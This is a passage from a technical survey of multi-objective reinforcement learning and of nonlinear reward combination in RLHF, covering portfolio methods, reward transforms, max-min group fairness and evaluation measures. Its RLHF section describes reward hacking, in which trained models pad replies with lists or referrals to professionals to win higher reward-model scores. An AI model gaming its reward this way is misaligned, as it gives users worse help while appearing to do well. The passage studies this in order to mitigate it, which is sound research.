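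Suppose the available policies are (9, 1) and (4, 4). With α = 0.8, the algorithm starts at p ≈ −3.1, where (4, 4) is best. Its score of 4 is exactly 80% of the best score at p = 1, so the algorithm stops with one policy. With α = 0.9, the first search ends at p ≈ 0.64, where (9, 1) is best, so the algorithm adds it.

Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies is at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This bound doesn't depend on the number of people and holds under both SER and ESR. For κ = 10 and α = 0.9, the proof gives a limit of about 45 policies. The proof assumes that all rewards are positive and that a solver finds the exact optimum for each p.

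They tested the algorithm on a taxi with four routes, on disaster aid for twelve groups of neighbourhoods, and on a real maternal health programme in India whose staff can phone only some of the participants each week. The table gives the share of the best score that each portfolio achieves at the worst p. The comparison methods either picked values of p at random and used the best policy for each, or picked policies at random.

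| Problem | Policies kept | Portfolio algorithm | Random values of p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health programme | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| Health programme | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 8 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The portfolios are far smaller than the bound allows. The eight-policy taxi portfolio missed its target of 0.9, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exact optima. The theorem also doesn't cover the taxi problem, because its rewards include zeros and penalties of −10.

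In all three problems, the algorithm chose from a fixed list of already trained policies. Without such a list, each search step would require a new training run, and the four-policy portfolio for disaster aid took 43 steps. Kim and colleagues therefore offer a version that needs fewer steps. It starts with a low p and p = 1, then repeatedly splits the interval that seems worst covered. It reached 0.921 on disaster aid with four steps, and 0.990 on the health programme with seven steps instead of 69. This version is probably the better starting point for a designer who has to train every policy from scratch.

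### Training a policy for each sampled utility

A designer who can't assume a family such as the power means can instead sample many utility functions and train a policy for each. DPMORL, Cai and colleagues' version of this approach, represents each utility function by a small neural network with no negative weights, so the utility never falls when an objective rises. It adjusts these networks to make each function differ from the one most similar to it, in both values and slopes. It also adds 0.01 times the average of the objectives to each function, which makes the function strictly increasing.

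DPMORL trains a policy for each utility function with the standard algorithm PPO. As in other ESR methods, the state includes the accrued reward, and the reward for each step is the change in utility. PPO discounts later rewards, so DPMORL divides the change at step t by γᵗ to cancel the discounting. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies a change at step 500 by about 150, which could make learning noisier in long episodes.

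Cai and colleagues used DPMORL to train 20 policies on each of five problems, with 10 million steps per policy. They compared it with methods designed for weighted sums, which also produced 20 policies each. In one test, they drew 100 random sets of minimum requirements on the returns and recorded, for each set, the highest probability with which any of the 20 policies met the requirements.

| Problem | DPMORL | Best other method |
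|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Running robot | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Mountain car | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Fruit tree | 0.67 | 0.65 |

This test favours DPMORL, because Cai and colleagues drew the requirements from the range of returns that DPMORL's policies produced. A method whose robot moves more slowly would fail many of these requirements, whatever trade-offs its policies offer.

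DPMORL also scored highest on four of the five problems when the test utilities were weighted sums. Well-trained methods for weighted sums should be hard to beat on that measure, so part of DPMORL's lead probably comes from better training, not from its wider range of utilities.

It is also unclear how many policies are enough. On the weighted-sum measure, five policies scored 97% as high as twenty for the hopping robot but only 47% as high for the running robot. The running robot's score with twenty policies was 1,749 in this comparison and 1,190 in the main results, so scores seem to vary considerably between runs. Sampling more utility functions doesn't always add useful policies. In the three-action example, it would produce at most three different actions under ESR, however many functions were sampled.

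### Adapting one network to changing utilities

Deschamps and colleagues object that DPMORL must store a complete policy for each utility function and can't share what it learns between them. They study a user whose utility keeps changing, like the commuter with an emergency, and require a single network of fixed size to adapt without knowing which utilities will come next.

Utility-based soft masking uses the grid of average utilities proposed for describing a nonlinear preference. It lists the values of the cells, which lie between 0 and 1, and adds ones until there is a value for each weight in a layer of the network. It then multiplies each weight by its value. Similar utilities therefore mask the weights in similar ways, while the weights multiplied by the added ones are fully active for every utility.

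The grid becomes coarser as objectives are added. A layer with 64 × 64 weights can hold 64 levels per objective when there are two objectives, 16 when there are three and 4 when there are six. Halving the utility function u doesn't change which policy is best, but it halves every masked weight, so a designer should use a fixed scale, such as 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best.

Deschamps and colleagues added the mask to EUPG, the policy-gradient method for ESR. They trained the agent on a sequence of random utility functions, 3 in deep-sea treasure and 20 in the other problems. The table shows the agent's average utility after training, measured on a larger set of random utility functions. The last column gives the result for the better of two existing methods for preserving earlier learning. They didn't test those two methods on deep-sea treasure.

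| Problem | Objectives | EUPG alone | EUPG with masking | EUPG with best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea treasure | 2 | 0.420 | 0.460 | – |
| Collecting shapes in four rooms | 3 | 0.514 | 0.768 | 0.638 |
| Mining two ores while saving fuel | 3 | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.839 |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 0.269 | 0.270 | 0.380 |

The mask helped most in the four rooms and made almost no difference in the fruit tree, where the agent chooses left or right at each branch until it reaches a fruit. All the agents there settled on one fruit for the first utility and hardly changed afterwards. The existing method that scored 0.380 penalises changes to important weights, but Deschamps and colleagues think it did better because the penalty encouraged exploration. Other forms of regularisation gave similar improvements.

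These results suggest that one network can serve several nonlinear utilities when there are few objectives. The comparison doesn't include DPMORL, which needs more storage than the setting allows, so we can't tell how much performance the agent loses by not having a separate policy for each utility.

### Choosing from the set

With soft masking, the user must still state a preference, because the network needs the current utility function as an input. With a stored set of policies, the designer can calculate each policy's score for a user who can state u. Other users can compare the policies directly, and 19 consistent pairwise choices are enough to find the favourite among 20.

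ESR users need to see more than average outcomes, just as they do when answering elicitation questions. In the earlier comparison of A and B, a table of averages would show A as better on one objective and equal on the other, hiding the reason to choose B. For the health programme, Kim and colleagues chart how each of three policies affects different age and education groups, so staff can choose a policy without discussing p.

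A user may also dislike every policy in the set. Suppose a third option worth (6.5, 2) is available besides (9, 1) and (4, 4), and mixing is not allowed. No power mean with p up to 1 ranks it first, so even a portfolio that achieves 100% for every p can leave it out. It is the best option for a committee that must give each person at least 2 and then wants the largest total. If the committee rejects both stored policies, the designer should replace the power mean with a constraint, because adding more values of p won't help.

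## Combining several reward models when training language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts their choices. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer reply y to reply y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid. Developers then train the language model to write replies with high scores, with a KL penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

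Xiong and Singh (2025) point out in *Projection Optimization* that people find it easier to judge which of two essays is more novel, clearer or more correct than which is better overall. Developers therefore often train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, or for different groups of users, and usually combine the scores in a weighted sum. One practical advantage of a weighted sum is that adding a constant to one model's scores doesn't change which reply ranks first. Another is that developers can train one language model per objective and combine them without further training. This works because the best model for a weighted sum gives each reply a probability proportional to the product of the separate models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. The same method doesn't work when the scores are combined nonlinearly.

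A designer can apply a nonlinear function to the reward models' scores for each reply. If one reply counts as one episode, this gives an expected scalarised returns (ESR) objective. Standard RLHF algorithms can maximise it without tracking accrued rewards, because the scores arrive only when the reply is finished. A designer can instead apply a nonlinear welfare function to the average satisfaction of each group of users, which gives a scalarised expected returns (SER) objective.

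### Rewarding replies that are good on every criterion

Suppose two replies score (4, −2) and (1, 1) for helpfulness and harmlessness. With equal weights they tie, so a very helpful but harmful reply earns as much as one that does fairly well on both. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead compare each score with that of a reference reply and add the log-sigmoids of the differences:

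u = log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + log σ(r₂ − r₂ʳᵉᶠ)

They call a reply "good" on a criterion if people would prefer it to the reference on that criterion. Each sigmoid is then the probability that the reply is good on one criterion. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and the reply, the product of the sigmoids is the probability that it is good on both, and u is the logarithm of that product. With both reference scores at 0, the example gives:

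| Scores | Sum | Good on helpfulness | Good on harmlessness | Good on both | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | 2 | 98% | 12% | 12% | −2.15 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 73% | 73% | 53% | −0.63 |

The two judgements may not be independent, for instance because lenient raters approve of a reply on both counts. But however the judgements are related, the balanced reply has at least a 46% probability of being good on both counts and the other reply has at most 12%, so the balanced reply still ranks higher here.

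The transform also flattens at high scores. Suppose one reply beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second reply's probability to the first's by about ten, while training on log-sigmoids increases it by only 1%.

The log-sigmoid is almost a straight line far below the reference, so a sum of log-sigmoids behaves much like an ordinary sum there. For example, it gives (−8, −2) a score of −10.13 and (−5, −5) a score of −10.01. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a reference that represents a good reply but one the model can realistically beat.

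They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, both in RLHF and when the researchers sampled up to 191 replies and kept the one with the highest combined score. The improvement also appeared when the model had changed very little from its starting point. Models have little chance to exploit errors in the scores at that stage, so it probably came from rewarding balance between the two criteria.

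But the test favours the method, because "above the median on both" is almost exactly what the log-sigmoid sum rewards. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models used to train the language model, so it may share some of their errors.

### Fixing the zero of each score

Nonlinear functions are sensitive to the zero point, and the zero of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so adding any number to all the scores for that prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Suppose the harmlessness model had given scores 6 points higher for the prompt above. The replies would then score (4, 4) and (1, 7). Their ordinary sums would still be equal, but without a reference, the sum of log-sigmoids would now be higher for the first reply (−0.04 versus −0.31).

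Subtracting the reference reply's score solves this, because the same 6 points cancel. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on helpfulness alone, the subtraction and the log-sigmoid improved on the raw score only when used together. The log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than the raw score, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

The designer still has to choose the reference. When training for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's replies to each prompt. When combining the two in RLHF, they used the 75th percentile for helpfulness, to give it slightly more emphasis. Lowering the reference for one criterion makes its score flatten sooner, so more of the training pressure falls on the other. The reference therefore acts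 much like a weight, but people can probably discuss what would be good enough more easily than how large a weight should be.

The scale of the scores is less arbitrary than their zero point, but it measures agreement among raters, not importance. A gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring reply. If 95% of raters prefer one layout to another, the gap is 2.9, while a serious medical error that only 73% of raters notice produces a gap of 1. Subtracting a reference score doesn't correct this, so the designer needs other evidence about how much each difference matters.

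### When the scores are imperfect

A reward model only approximates what people want, and with enough training a language model will learn to produce replies that score well without being better. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on raw scores increasingly formatted their answers as lists or told users to consult a professional. Training on the transformed scores reduced both behaviours, because a reply that already scores well gains little from exploiting the reward model further.

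In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several transforms on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses σ(r − rʳᵉᶠ) without the logarithm, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The table shows some results after one pass through the training prompts. The first results column gives the length-adjusted rate at which a language-model judge preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's, and the second gives results on a separate conversation benchmark.

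| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No RLHF | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid with reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid with reference (PAR) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid prevented most of the collapse but did not clearly improve on the starting model. One possible reason is that it has no lower limit, so very bad replies still produce large negative rewards that destabilise training. But a limit alone is not enough. The clipped score has limits, but they rise with the running average, so the model can keep gaining by pushing its scores higher.

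The weak KL penalty in this test may have contributed as much to the collapse under raw scores as the reward did. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in another run, the raw-score model's win rate improved. They also acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint, the best version of the model saved during training. Its main advantage is giving developers more time to stop training before the model gets worse. The effect was smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that does not train a separate network to predict rewards.

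Another remedy is to cap a score at the point where it stops being reliable. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a lower cap reduced over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work that uses such a limit as a constraint on each reward model's score, but finding the limit required the true ratings that the reward models were meant to replace.

Saturation protects against errors in high scores, but it can make errors in low scores more damaging. At (4, −2), the log-sigmoid sum rises about 49 times as fast with the second score as with the first. If the harmlessness model mistakenly gave −2 to a harmless reply about medication, training would mostly correct for a problem that doesn't exist. A weighted sum would give that mistake no extra influence.

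### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Fu and colleagues tested transforms of a single reward. Adding PAR rewards for several criteria would give a sum that can't be read as "good on every criterion", because the pairs (10, −10) and (0, 0) would both total 1 after the transform. Multiplying the PAR rewards keeps that reading, giving almost 0 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second.

When OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, it multiplied two scores to compute the reward for each reply to a safety-related prompt. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) defines this reward as h·s, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with a written safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A reply that seriously violates the policy has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A refusal that offers useful alternatives can still get a high reward.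 The zero of s is meaningful because it stands for a definite violation instead of coming from pairwise comparisons.

The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness while strictly obeying the policy, but a product doesn't enforce strict obedience when violations are minor. A fully helpful reply with s = 0.6 earns 0.6, while a fully compliant reply with h = 0.5 earns 0.5. If the policy must hold strictly, the designer should use a constraint or set s to 0 for every violation.

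Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other with the new method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other's in 30%. In automated grading, the new model gave more safe replies to requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, but slightly fewer to openly malicious requests about illicit activity.

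These results support the training method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplication caused the improvement. The new model also learned from different example answers, which included partial help as well as full answers and refusals. Training another model on a weighted sum of the same h and s would isolate the effect of the formula.

### Balancing groups of users

When people disagree, a single reward model learns an average of their preferences, weighted by how many comparisons each group contributes. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem by mixing two groups of simulated users with different tastes and testing how often the reward model predicted each group's choices.

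| Majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

At a 10:1 ratio, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when a model trains on a single reward. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

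Their alternative maximises the expected reward of the worst-off group:

1. Assign each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, retrain each reward model on its own users, and repeat until the groups settle.
2. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model.
3. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, then return to step 2.

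They tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open model from 2023. GPT-4 simulated the users and judged the replies. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model to the original.

| Pair of groups | Max-min training | Single reward, groups of equal size | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
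| Third pair | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The large gains are over the 10:1 models. The max-min models apparently learned from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Most of the gains there are between one and four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with only 50 test prompts.

Each reward model's arbitrary zero point matters here too. If two groups have expected rewards of 1 and 2, the algorithm trains for the first group. Subtracting 3 from all of the second group's scores leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but the algorithm now trains for the second group because its expected reward is −1. A designer can avoid this by measuring each group's gain over the starting model, much as Nash bargaining measures gains over the outcome if negotiation fails. The gains still have to be comparable between groups.

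Like any SER objective, max-min training balances average rewards rather than the reward for each reply, so the model may alternate between styles that each please only one group. That may suit people who ask hundreds of questions, but not someone who asks one important question and gets the wrong style.

Xiong and Singh extend this approach from the minimum to power means. The designer specifies a target set of acceptable average scores, such as those whose power mean is at least c. The algorithm measures the current averages, finds the nearest point in the target set, and uses the direction to that point as the weights for the next weighted sum. For example, if both averages must be at least 2 and they are currently (4, 1), the nearest acceptable point is (4, 2), so all the weight goes to the second objective. Each round combines existing single-objective models, so it needs no new training.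 To set the zero point of the scores, the theory assumes that a known base model has the same average score on every objective.

They tested a power mean with p = 1/2 on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, measuring how far each method's average scores were from the target set. For helpfulness and harmlessness with equal weights, the distance was 0.015 for their method and 0.103 for a fixed weighted sum. Training directly on the power mean of each reply's scores gave 1.314. That baseline had to replace negative scores with zero, which removes the incentive to improve them. It was also trained on an ESR objective but judged by SER, so its failure is weak evidence about nonlinear rewards in general.

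With a KL penalty, a concave welfare function of group averages is mainly a way to choose weights. The penalty makes the best policy for each set of weights unique, so some fixed weights lead to the same policy as the welfare function. Xiong and Singh's fixed-sum baseline might therefore have matched their method if they had tuned its weights. Functions applied within each reply, however, can favour a compromise that no weighted sum selects.

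More recent work seeks guarantees for each group. *Nash learning from human feedback* (named after Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare) has a guarantee on average welfare across the population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that this doesn't protect subgroups, and studies whether one policy can give the same guarantee to many groups at once. A designer could train a separate policy for each group if the groups didn't overlap, but someone who is both elderly and a nurse belongs to two groups and can receive replies from only one policy.

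### One model for many utility functions

A developer who doesn't know the users' utility functions can train one model for several possible functions. In *UC-MOA*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate ten increasing, nonlinear functions in the same way as DPMORL. They calculate each recorded reply's utility under every function and convert each utility to a percentile among all the replies. They add to the prompt a token naming the function that gives the reply its highest percentile, and train the model to produce the reply from the prompt and token. In later rounds, they generate new replies with the model, remove those with low utility, label the rest and train on them.

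The experiments compared UC-MOA with two other methods on Llama 2 7B, using two tasks: acting as a general assistant and summarising Reddit posts. Rewards-in-Context writes the desired scores into the prompt as numbers, and language models often handle numbers badly. Rewarded Soups trains a model for each objective and averages the models' parameters. The last column shows how well each method met randomly chosen minimum scores for harmlessness and humour, using the same measure as for DPMORL.

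| Method | GPU hours, assistant | GPU hours, summaries | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC-MOA | 11.3 | 2.8 | 0.72 |
| Rewarded Soups | 69.5 | 15.9 | 0.67 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.3 | 5.7 | 0.56 |

UC-MOA also achieved better trade-offs between average scores than either competitor. Replacing the nonlinear functions with weighted sums made its results somewhat worse, which suggests that the nonlinearity helped. Five functions did slightly worse than ten, and fifteen did no better than ten.

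The labels are only a rough guide to what a user wants. They identify the function on which a reply does relatively best, even if it does poorly on every function. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the winning percentile is about 68, so almost a third of replies are better by that function. The filter in the later rounds should reduce this problem.

The way the system chooses a function for each user is a more serious problem. The user supplies only a weight for each objective, which the system converts into a target score between the lowest and highest in the training data. It then picks the function with the largest value at those target scores, using raw values instead of percentiles. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and one function is the square root of the average score while another is the square of that average. The square root is never smaller, so the system would choose it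 for almost every user, including those whose preferences the square describes better.

Users who can state their own utility function don't need this step. A developer can use that function to score sample replies for each of the ten tokens and keep the token with the highest average score, as with a stored set of policies.

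## Testing whether the trained agent follows the stated preference

A trained agent may score poorly on the utility function u it was trained for, which is a fault in the training, or it may score well while the user dislikes what it does, which is a fault in u. The designer should test for these two faults separately.

### Scoring new episodes with the chosen criterion

An algorithm's value estimates from training are a poor basis for judging a policy. Hayes and colleagues warn that these estimates can be noisy or systematically biased, so a user who relies on them may miss the best policy and get less than expected from the one chosen. Hayes and colleagues recommend evaluating policies separately and thoroughly before anyone selects one.

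From the same test episodes, the designer can compute both the utility of the average return (the SER score) and the average utility (the ESR score). The score that matches the chosen criterion is the result, and the other helps diagnose problems. A large gap means individual episodes differ a lot from the average. The coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10), for example, scored 36 under SER and 11 under ESR. If an ESR user's agent shows a gap like this, the algorithm may have been optimising SER.

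A small gap between the average utility and the utility of the average return is weaker evidence than a large one. Suppose a policy returns (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10) equally often, and the utility is (x + 1)(y + 1). Both scores are 36, yet no episode comes close to the average return of (5, 5), so the returns are worth plotting as well.

The SER score, unlike the ESR score, is also biased when it is estimated from few test episodes. For the coin flip, the estimate averages 33.5 with ten episodes and 35.75 with a hundred, while the true value is 36.

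Training again with a different random seed can produce a different policy, so the designer should score each trained agent separately and report the spread. Suppose half the runs produce agents with value vector (10, 0) and the other half produce agents with (0, 10). Averaging these vectors gives (5, 5), which has an SER score of 36, although each agent scores 11.

The results should report the worst episodes separately, along with the number of episodes tested. If no failure appears in n episodes, the designer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, for example, the rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

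### Why hypervolume is the wrong measure

Research papers often judge algorithms by hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area that a set of value vectors dominates, down to a chosen reference point. If the reference point is (0, 0), the vectors (9, 1) and (1, 9) each cover an area of 9 and overlap by 1, so together they cover 17. The single vector (4, 4) covers 16. Hypervolume ranks the first set higher, but a user whose utility is the product of the objectives gets 9 from either policy in the first set and 16 from the policy in the second.

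Moving the reference point to (1, 1) changes the areas to 0 and 9, which reverses the ranking without changing any policy. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this sensitivity but still uses hypervolume as one of its two main measures. *PRISM* (2026) adds that hypervolume values are hard to interpret because they have no direct link to utility. In a dam-control experiment by Hayes and colleagues, one training iteration almost doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%.

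*PRISM* also reports a score that combines each objective's average return with its standard deviation. The score reflects risk but, like a sum of transformed objectives, does not capture which returns occur together.

Hypervolume is also a poor guide to whether a user gets the policy they asked for. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that an agent can achieve a high hypervolume even if it comes close to the Pareto front only some of the time. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that takes the user's weights as an input with an ordinary agent that ignores them. MOBA in the table is a multiplayer battle game.

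| Game | Hypervolume, ignores weights | Hypervolume, uses weights | Expected utility, ignores weights | Expected utility, uses weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.33 | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 5.68 | 5.82 |

The agent that ignored the weights did better on both measures in two of the three games, so neither measure shows whether an agent responds to the user. Expected utility can still be a valid measure, since an agent that plays much better may please most users even if they can't steer it. The scores come from the best of 30 trained agents per method, so someone who trains only once should expect lower scores.

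### Expected utility and utility loss

A designer with one known utility function and one policy needs only the score under the chosen criterion. For a set of policies meant for several possible users, Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, proposed two measures based on utility. If S is the set, they are

expected utility = average over users u of the highest u(V) in S

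maximal utility loss = maximum over users u of (highest attainable u(V) − highest u(V) in S)

For ESR, the expected utility of the return replaces u(V). Both measures depend on which users the designer includes. In the table, the attainable policies have values (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4), and mixing policies is not allowed.

| Measure and users | {(9, 1), (1, 9)} | {(4, 4)} |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, weighted sums with uniformly distributed weights | 7 | 4 |
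| Expected utility, everyone uses the product | 9 | 16 |
| Maximal loss, all weighted sums | 0 | 5 |
| Maximal loss, all power means with p up to 1 | 3 | 1 |

The scale of each utility matters too. Suppose some users take a weighted sum of the objectives and the rest multiply them. The second set then has the higher expected utility if more than 30% of users multiply. Using the geometric mean for those users instead, which ranks outcomes identically, raises that threshold to 75%. Averaging over users compares people, just as a welfare function does, so the designer should put all the utilities on a common scale and be able to defend that choice of scale.

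Most researchers test with weighted sums. The function for computing expected utility in MORL-Baselines, a widely available software library, applies a weighted sum unless the designer supplies another utility (*Performance indicators*). *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which is about humanoid robots, samples 50 weight vectors from a distribution that favours lopsided weights. Such tests can't detect a missing compromise. For example, adding (4, 4) to the first set raises the utility of a user who multiplies the objectives from 9 to 16, but leaves the expected utility for weighted sums at 7.

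Deschamps and colleagues point out that there is no simple uniform distribution over nonlinear utilities. To sample a utility function, they put the cells of their utility grid in a random order in which each cell comes after every cell it dominates. They then draw a random number for each cell and assign the numbers in increasing order, so utility never falls when an objective rises. This tests a far wider range of preferences than weighted sums do, but nothing suggests that real users' preferences follow this distribution. If the designer has elicited a range of plausible parameters, sampling from that range is more relevant.

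Calculating maximal utility loss requires a set of possible users and the best attainable policies for comparison, but not a distribution over users. When the best policies are unknown, Hayes and colleagues suggest pooling the policies found by all the algorithms being compared. If every algorithm missed the same compromise, the pooled set would miss it too, and the loss would look smaller than it is. The worst case may also be rare. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) similarly notes that a related measure bounds the largest loss but gives no information about the expected loss.

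Both formulas assume that each user receives the best policy in the set, but a network that takes a preference as input may run a worse one. Suppose the user puts a weight of 0.9 on the first objective and 0.1 on the second. If the network can produce a policy that scores (9, 1) but runs one that scores (1, 9), the formulas use a value of 8.2, while the user gets 1.8. The designer should therefore score the policy that such a network actually runs for each preference.

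### Finding faults in the algorithm

An agent can meet every stated requirement and still be far from the best policy. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) studies this in Space Traders, a problem small enough to solve by hand. A ship carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, indirect route that always succeeds, take a direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or teleport, which takes no time but succeeds 85% of the time. The user wants at least an 88% chance of completing the trip and, subject to that, the shortest average time.

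Among the nine deterministic policies, the best is direct out and indirect back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average. (With randomisation, a ship that takes the indirect route out 20% of the time, teleports out otherwise and always returns indirectly would succeed exactly 88% of the time and take only 11.2.)

The algorithms are forms of Q-learning that estimate a value for each objective and choose actions by applying the threshold to those estimates. Each algorithm ran 20 times, for 20,000 episodes per run. The table shows how many runs ended with the best deterministic policy.

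| Method | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-objective Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of −1 for a failed trip | 10 | 20 |
| Statistics about episodes that miss the current state (MOSS) | 15 | 20 |
| Commitment to a complete policy at the start | 14 | 20 |

One cause of failure is that the standard method decides from local information. At planet B, the agent chooses the direct route home because it is faster than the indirect route and succeeds 90% of the time, above the 88% threshold. This choice doesn't account for trips that failed before reaching B. To keep the overall success rate above the threshold, the agent must then take the indirect route out. The resulting policy takes 19.9 units of time, but it also succeeds 90% of the time, so its success rate would not reveal the fault.

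The other cause is noise in the value estimates. With the study's learning rate of 0.01, a running estimate of a 90% success rate has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, the same as the distance to the threshold. The best policy therefore appears to fail the requirement about a sixth of the time, while faster policies with 85% success sometimes appear to meet it. If the estimates are independent, the best policy ranks first about 64% of the time. This is close to the result for the method that commits to complete policies, which chose the best policy in 14 of 20 runs. That method makes no local decisions, so of the two causes, only noise can affect it.

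Lowering the learning rate removes most of the noise, but it doesn't correct local decisions. With the lower rate, the standard method chose the same wrong policy in all 20 runs, so agreement between seeds doesn't prove that an agent has learned the right policy.

The two repairs that keep local decisions also failed when the problem was changed slightly. When Ding and colleagues added an intermediate state to the direct route, the −1 reward no longer led to the best policy in any run. When they swapped the time costs of the two legs, MOSS still chose its old policy, which was no longer the best. Committing to complete policies is impractical beyond toy problems because the number of policies soon becomes too large. Ding and colleagues suggest policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy as a whole, as one alternative.

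Later work found related faults even in environments without randomness. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) uses the utility 2x − yz, where y and z are always negative. One initial action leads to a choice between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), both worth 9. An agent that breaks the tie at random learns their average, (7, −3, −3), which is worth only 5. It therefore prefers another initial action worth 7. Breaking ties in a fixed way lowered the share of trials with this failure by almost 30 percentage points but didn't eliminate it. Making one of the tied options worse by 0.0001 on the first objective solved the problem in almost every trial.

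They also simulated Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values by adding the same amount to every estimate in a version of deep-sea treasure. Weighted sums caused no mistakes, because every option's score rose equally. Chebyshev utilities caused some, and thresholds caused many, even when the added amount was small. For example, with a time threshold of −13, adding 2.5 makes a policy that takes 14 steps appear to qualify, which moves it from eighth place to first. Because the errors were artificial, these tests show how sensitive each utility is to errors, not how often real training goes wrong.

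A designer can look for such faults by building a small version of the problem with the same kind of randomness and the same utility, computing its best policy exactly, and training on it several times. If the algorithm fails on this version, good scores on the full problem are little reason to trust it.

### Changing the numbers and asking the user again

The agent's behavior should not change if the designer records a reward in different units or from a different zero point and converts the thresholds and other parameters to match. In Space Traders, giving −1 for a failed trip turns a success rate s into an average reward of 2s − 1, so the threshold has to move from 0.88 to 0.76. If the designer left it at 0.88, the agent would need to succeed 94% of the time, so it would have to use the indirect route both ways, which takes 22 units of time.

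If the user has no firm reason for a number, the designer should vary it and see what changes. For example, the best deterministic policies in Space Traders depend on the threshold.

| Required success rate | Best policy (out, back) | Actual success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Teleport, indirect | 85% | 8.5 |
| 86% | Direct, indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| 88% | Direct, indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
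| 90% | Direct, indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| 91% | Indirect, indirect | 100% | 22 |

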